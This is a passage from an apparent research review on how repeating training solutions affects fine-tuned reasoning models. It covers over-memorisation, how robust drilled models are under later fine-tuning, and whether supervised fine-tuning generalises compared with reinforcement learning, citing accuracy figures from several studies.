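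The training solutions did not have to be correct. After 16 epochs on 400 solutions, Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 when the solutions had wrong answers and 37.3% when they had correct ones. The paper suggests that repetition brings out abilities the original model already had, but leaves the cause as an open problem.

In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for problems that test accuracy can hide. They use "over-memorisation" to mean that a model has memorised its training data excessively and has high perplexity on test solutions, but still gets good test accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 maths examples. Its accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same after three epochs (75.6%) as after ten (76.4%), but its test perplexity was about 4.5 times as high after ten.

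They attribute the combination of correct answers and high test perplexity to the loss, which makes valid alternatives to the training wording less probable with every update. The model can still reach the right answer by its preferred route, while a reference solution that takes another route becomes very improbable. High test perplexity therefore indicates rigid wording and is not evidence of copying, because the reference solutions to test problems were not in the training data.

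Ruan and colleagues found that the later checkpoint was worse in several other ways:

| | After 3 epochs | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on six less similar test sets | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| GSM8K accuracy with an added opening sentence | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 14.5 points | 20.4 points |
| AUC for detecting training examples by their loss | 58.5% | 72.2% |

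The later checkpoint's solutions were also less varied. With three or more attempts at each question, it was less likely than the earlier checkpoint to answer correctly at least once. But the accuracy losses are small and come from a single pair of checkpoints. One test set of science and mathematics questions accounts for nearly half of the drop in the first row, and accuracy on another set rose. The loss of variety and the easier detection of training examples are clearer than the accuracy losses.

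Ruan and colleagues recommend training for one to four epochs and choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those with acceptable validation perplexity. Averaging the parameter changes of their two checkpoints worked better than using either alone, reaching 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the less similar test sets. Their advice on epochs seems to contradict the data repetition experiments, where Olmo3-7B kept improving up to about 16 epochs. Solution length may explain the difference. Llama, trained on shorter solutions, had already reached 75% by epoch 3, whereas models trained on long reasoning needed several epochs just to learn to stop. Variety also didn't suffer in the same way, since the share of problems that Olmo3-7B solved at least once rose from 40.1% after one epoch to 73.7% after 32.

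### Repeated solutions and later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a reasoning model again for another purpose. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, tested whether repetition affects how well the reasoning survives. The experiments used Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved 94.7% of the test problems, and trained it on its own correct solutions to other maths problems. Three models received the same number of updates:

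- The *drilled* model saw 579 solutions, one per problem, about eight times each.
- The *once-trained* model saw 4,480 different solutions once.
- The *fresh-solution* model practised the drilled model's problems equally often, but with a new solution at each visit.

Sheikh then trained all three models on tasks unrelated to solving maths problems. The table gives accuracy on 221 held-out MATH-500 problems, with prompts that made each model reason before answering.

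| Model | Before later training | One epoch of everyday instructions | 20 updates on instructions, triple learning rate | 20 updates on bare answers, triple learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

The fresh-solution model was trained on as few problems as the drilled model but was not harmed, so the damage came from repeating the same texts. Sheikh also found losses in two further training runs and in two other models, but under the harsher instruction training they ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points. A drilled model trained on each solution only about three times was almost unaffected.

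The drilled model retained its ability to reason. After the harsher instruction training, five updates on 160 new maths solutions closed 98% of its gap to the once-trained model, and 20 updates on reasoning with almost no mathematics did the same. Mixing a few of the original solutions into a gentler later stage prevented the damage. Training changed only a small set of added parameters in all of these models, so the result may differ when it changes every parameter.

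A duplicate rate would probably have given no warning. The drilled model's top prediction matched 90.7% of the tokens in its training solutions, compared with 85.1% for the original model, which Sheikh calls far from memorisation. Its average loss on those solutions was 0.277 per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.76. If every token had that probability, a sampled solution would match the training solution for only about three tokens before diverging. The openings of real solutions are more predictable, but the duplicate rate would still be low for solutions of this length.

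Sheikh found that the drilled model gave each token of the original model's solutions about 10% less probability on average, while the other two models barely changed. This drop was a warning sign, but it doesn't explain the damage, because another model trained without repeated texts showed no damage on either harsh test even though its probabilities had shifted three-quarters as much.

These results bear on Chen and colleagues' recipe, which follows fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The recipe gives the model several solutions to each problem, which resembles the fresh-solution training, but its 12 epochs still repeat each text. Sheikh's later stages did not train the model on mathematics, so they can't show what reinforcement learning on maths problems would do. A developer could find out by measuring accuracy again after the next stage.

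### Does fine-tuning memorise and reinforcement learning generalise?

In April 2026, Ren and colleagues challenged Chu and colleagues' claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. They point out that Chu and colleagues used synthetic tasks and did not train on long reasoning, and that other studies trained only briefly.

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long, checked solutions. After one epoch they saw the familiar pattern of large gains in maths and small gains or losses on other tasks. When they ran the training for eight epochs, scores on several other tasks fell at first, then recovered and ended above those of the original model. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems and from 44.1% to 63.3% on science questions. Someone who stopped training during the dip would have concluded that fine-tuning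 doesn't generalise.

Repetition also helped here. With the same number of updates and the same batch size, eight epochs on 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for one epoch on 20,000. Clear overfitting appeared only when Ren and colleagues combined 16 epochs with a high learning rate that never decreased.

The strongest evidence for a transferable method comes from a number game in which players combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The game takes trial and error but hardly any mathematical knowledge. After the 14-billion-parameter model was trained only on long solutions to this game, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 77.8% to 91.5%. The model could not have copied the MATH-500 answers from solutions to the game, although the training may have brought out skills it already had.

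The gains depended on the data and the model. Training on short human solutions of mixed quality lowered accuracy on the programming problems from 37.5% to 20.4%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model, close in size to the one in the experiment on *M*, gained little or got worse. Training on long reasoning also made the larger models more likely to answer harmful requests.

Supervised fine-tuning beat GRPO on all five reasoning tests when both used the same starting model, problems and number of updates. Ren and colleagues don't take this as proof that supervised fine-tuning is generally better, because the total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. Their results do show that a poor result after one epoch is weak evidence about what supervised fine-tuning can achieve.

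Duplicate rates could measure copying directly, in a debate that relies mostly on accuracy. If the rate on trained problems stayed near its baseline while scores on other tasks dipped, copied openings would be an unlikely cause of the dip. If the rate kept rising while those scores recovered, the model would be copying more and generalising better at the same time. Dividing by the length of the training solution is again safer than dividing by the length of the model's own solution, because the models' solutions grew much longer early in training and then shortened.

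Comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning this way is harder. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the training solutions, so it should produce a higher duplicate rate even when both models have learned the same method. A model trained only by reinforcement learning never receives those solutions, so its rate would be low almost regardless of what it had learned. A fairer reference set for that model would be its own earlier solutions that earned a reward, which the developers would have to save during training. Even then, the rate would measure copying only on trained problems, while the dispute is mainly about new kinds of task, for which the training data contain no solutions to copy.
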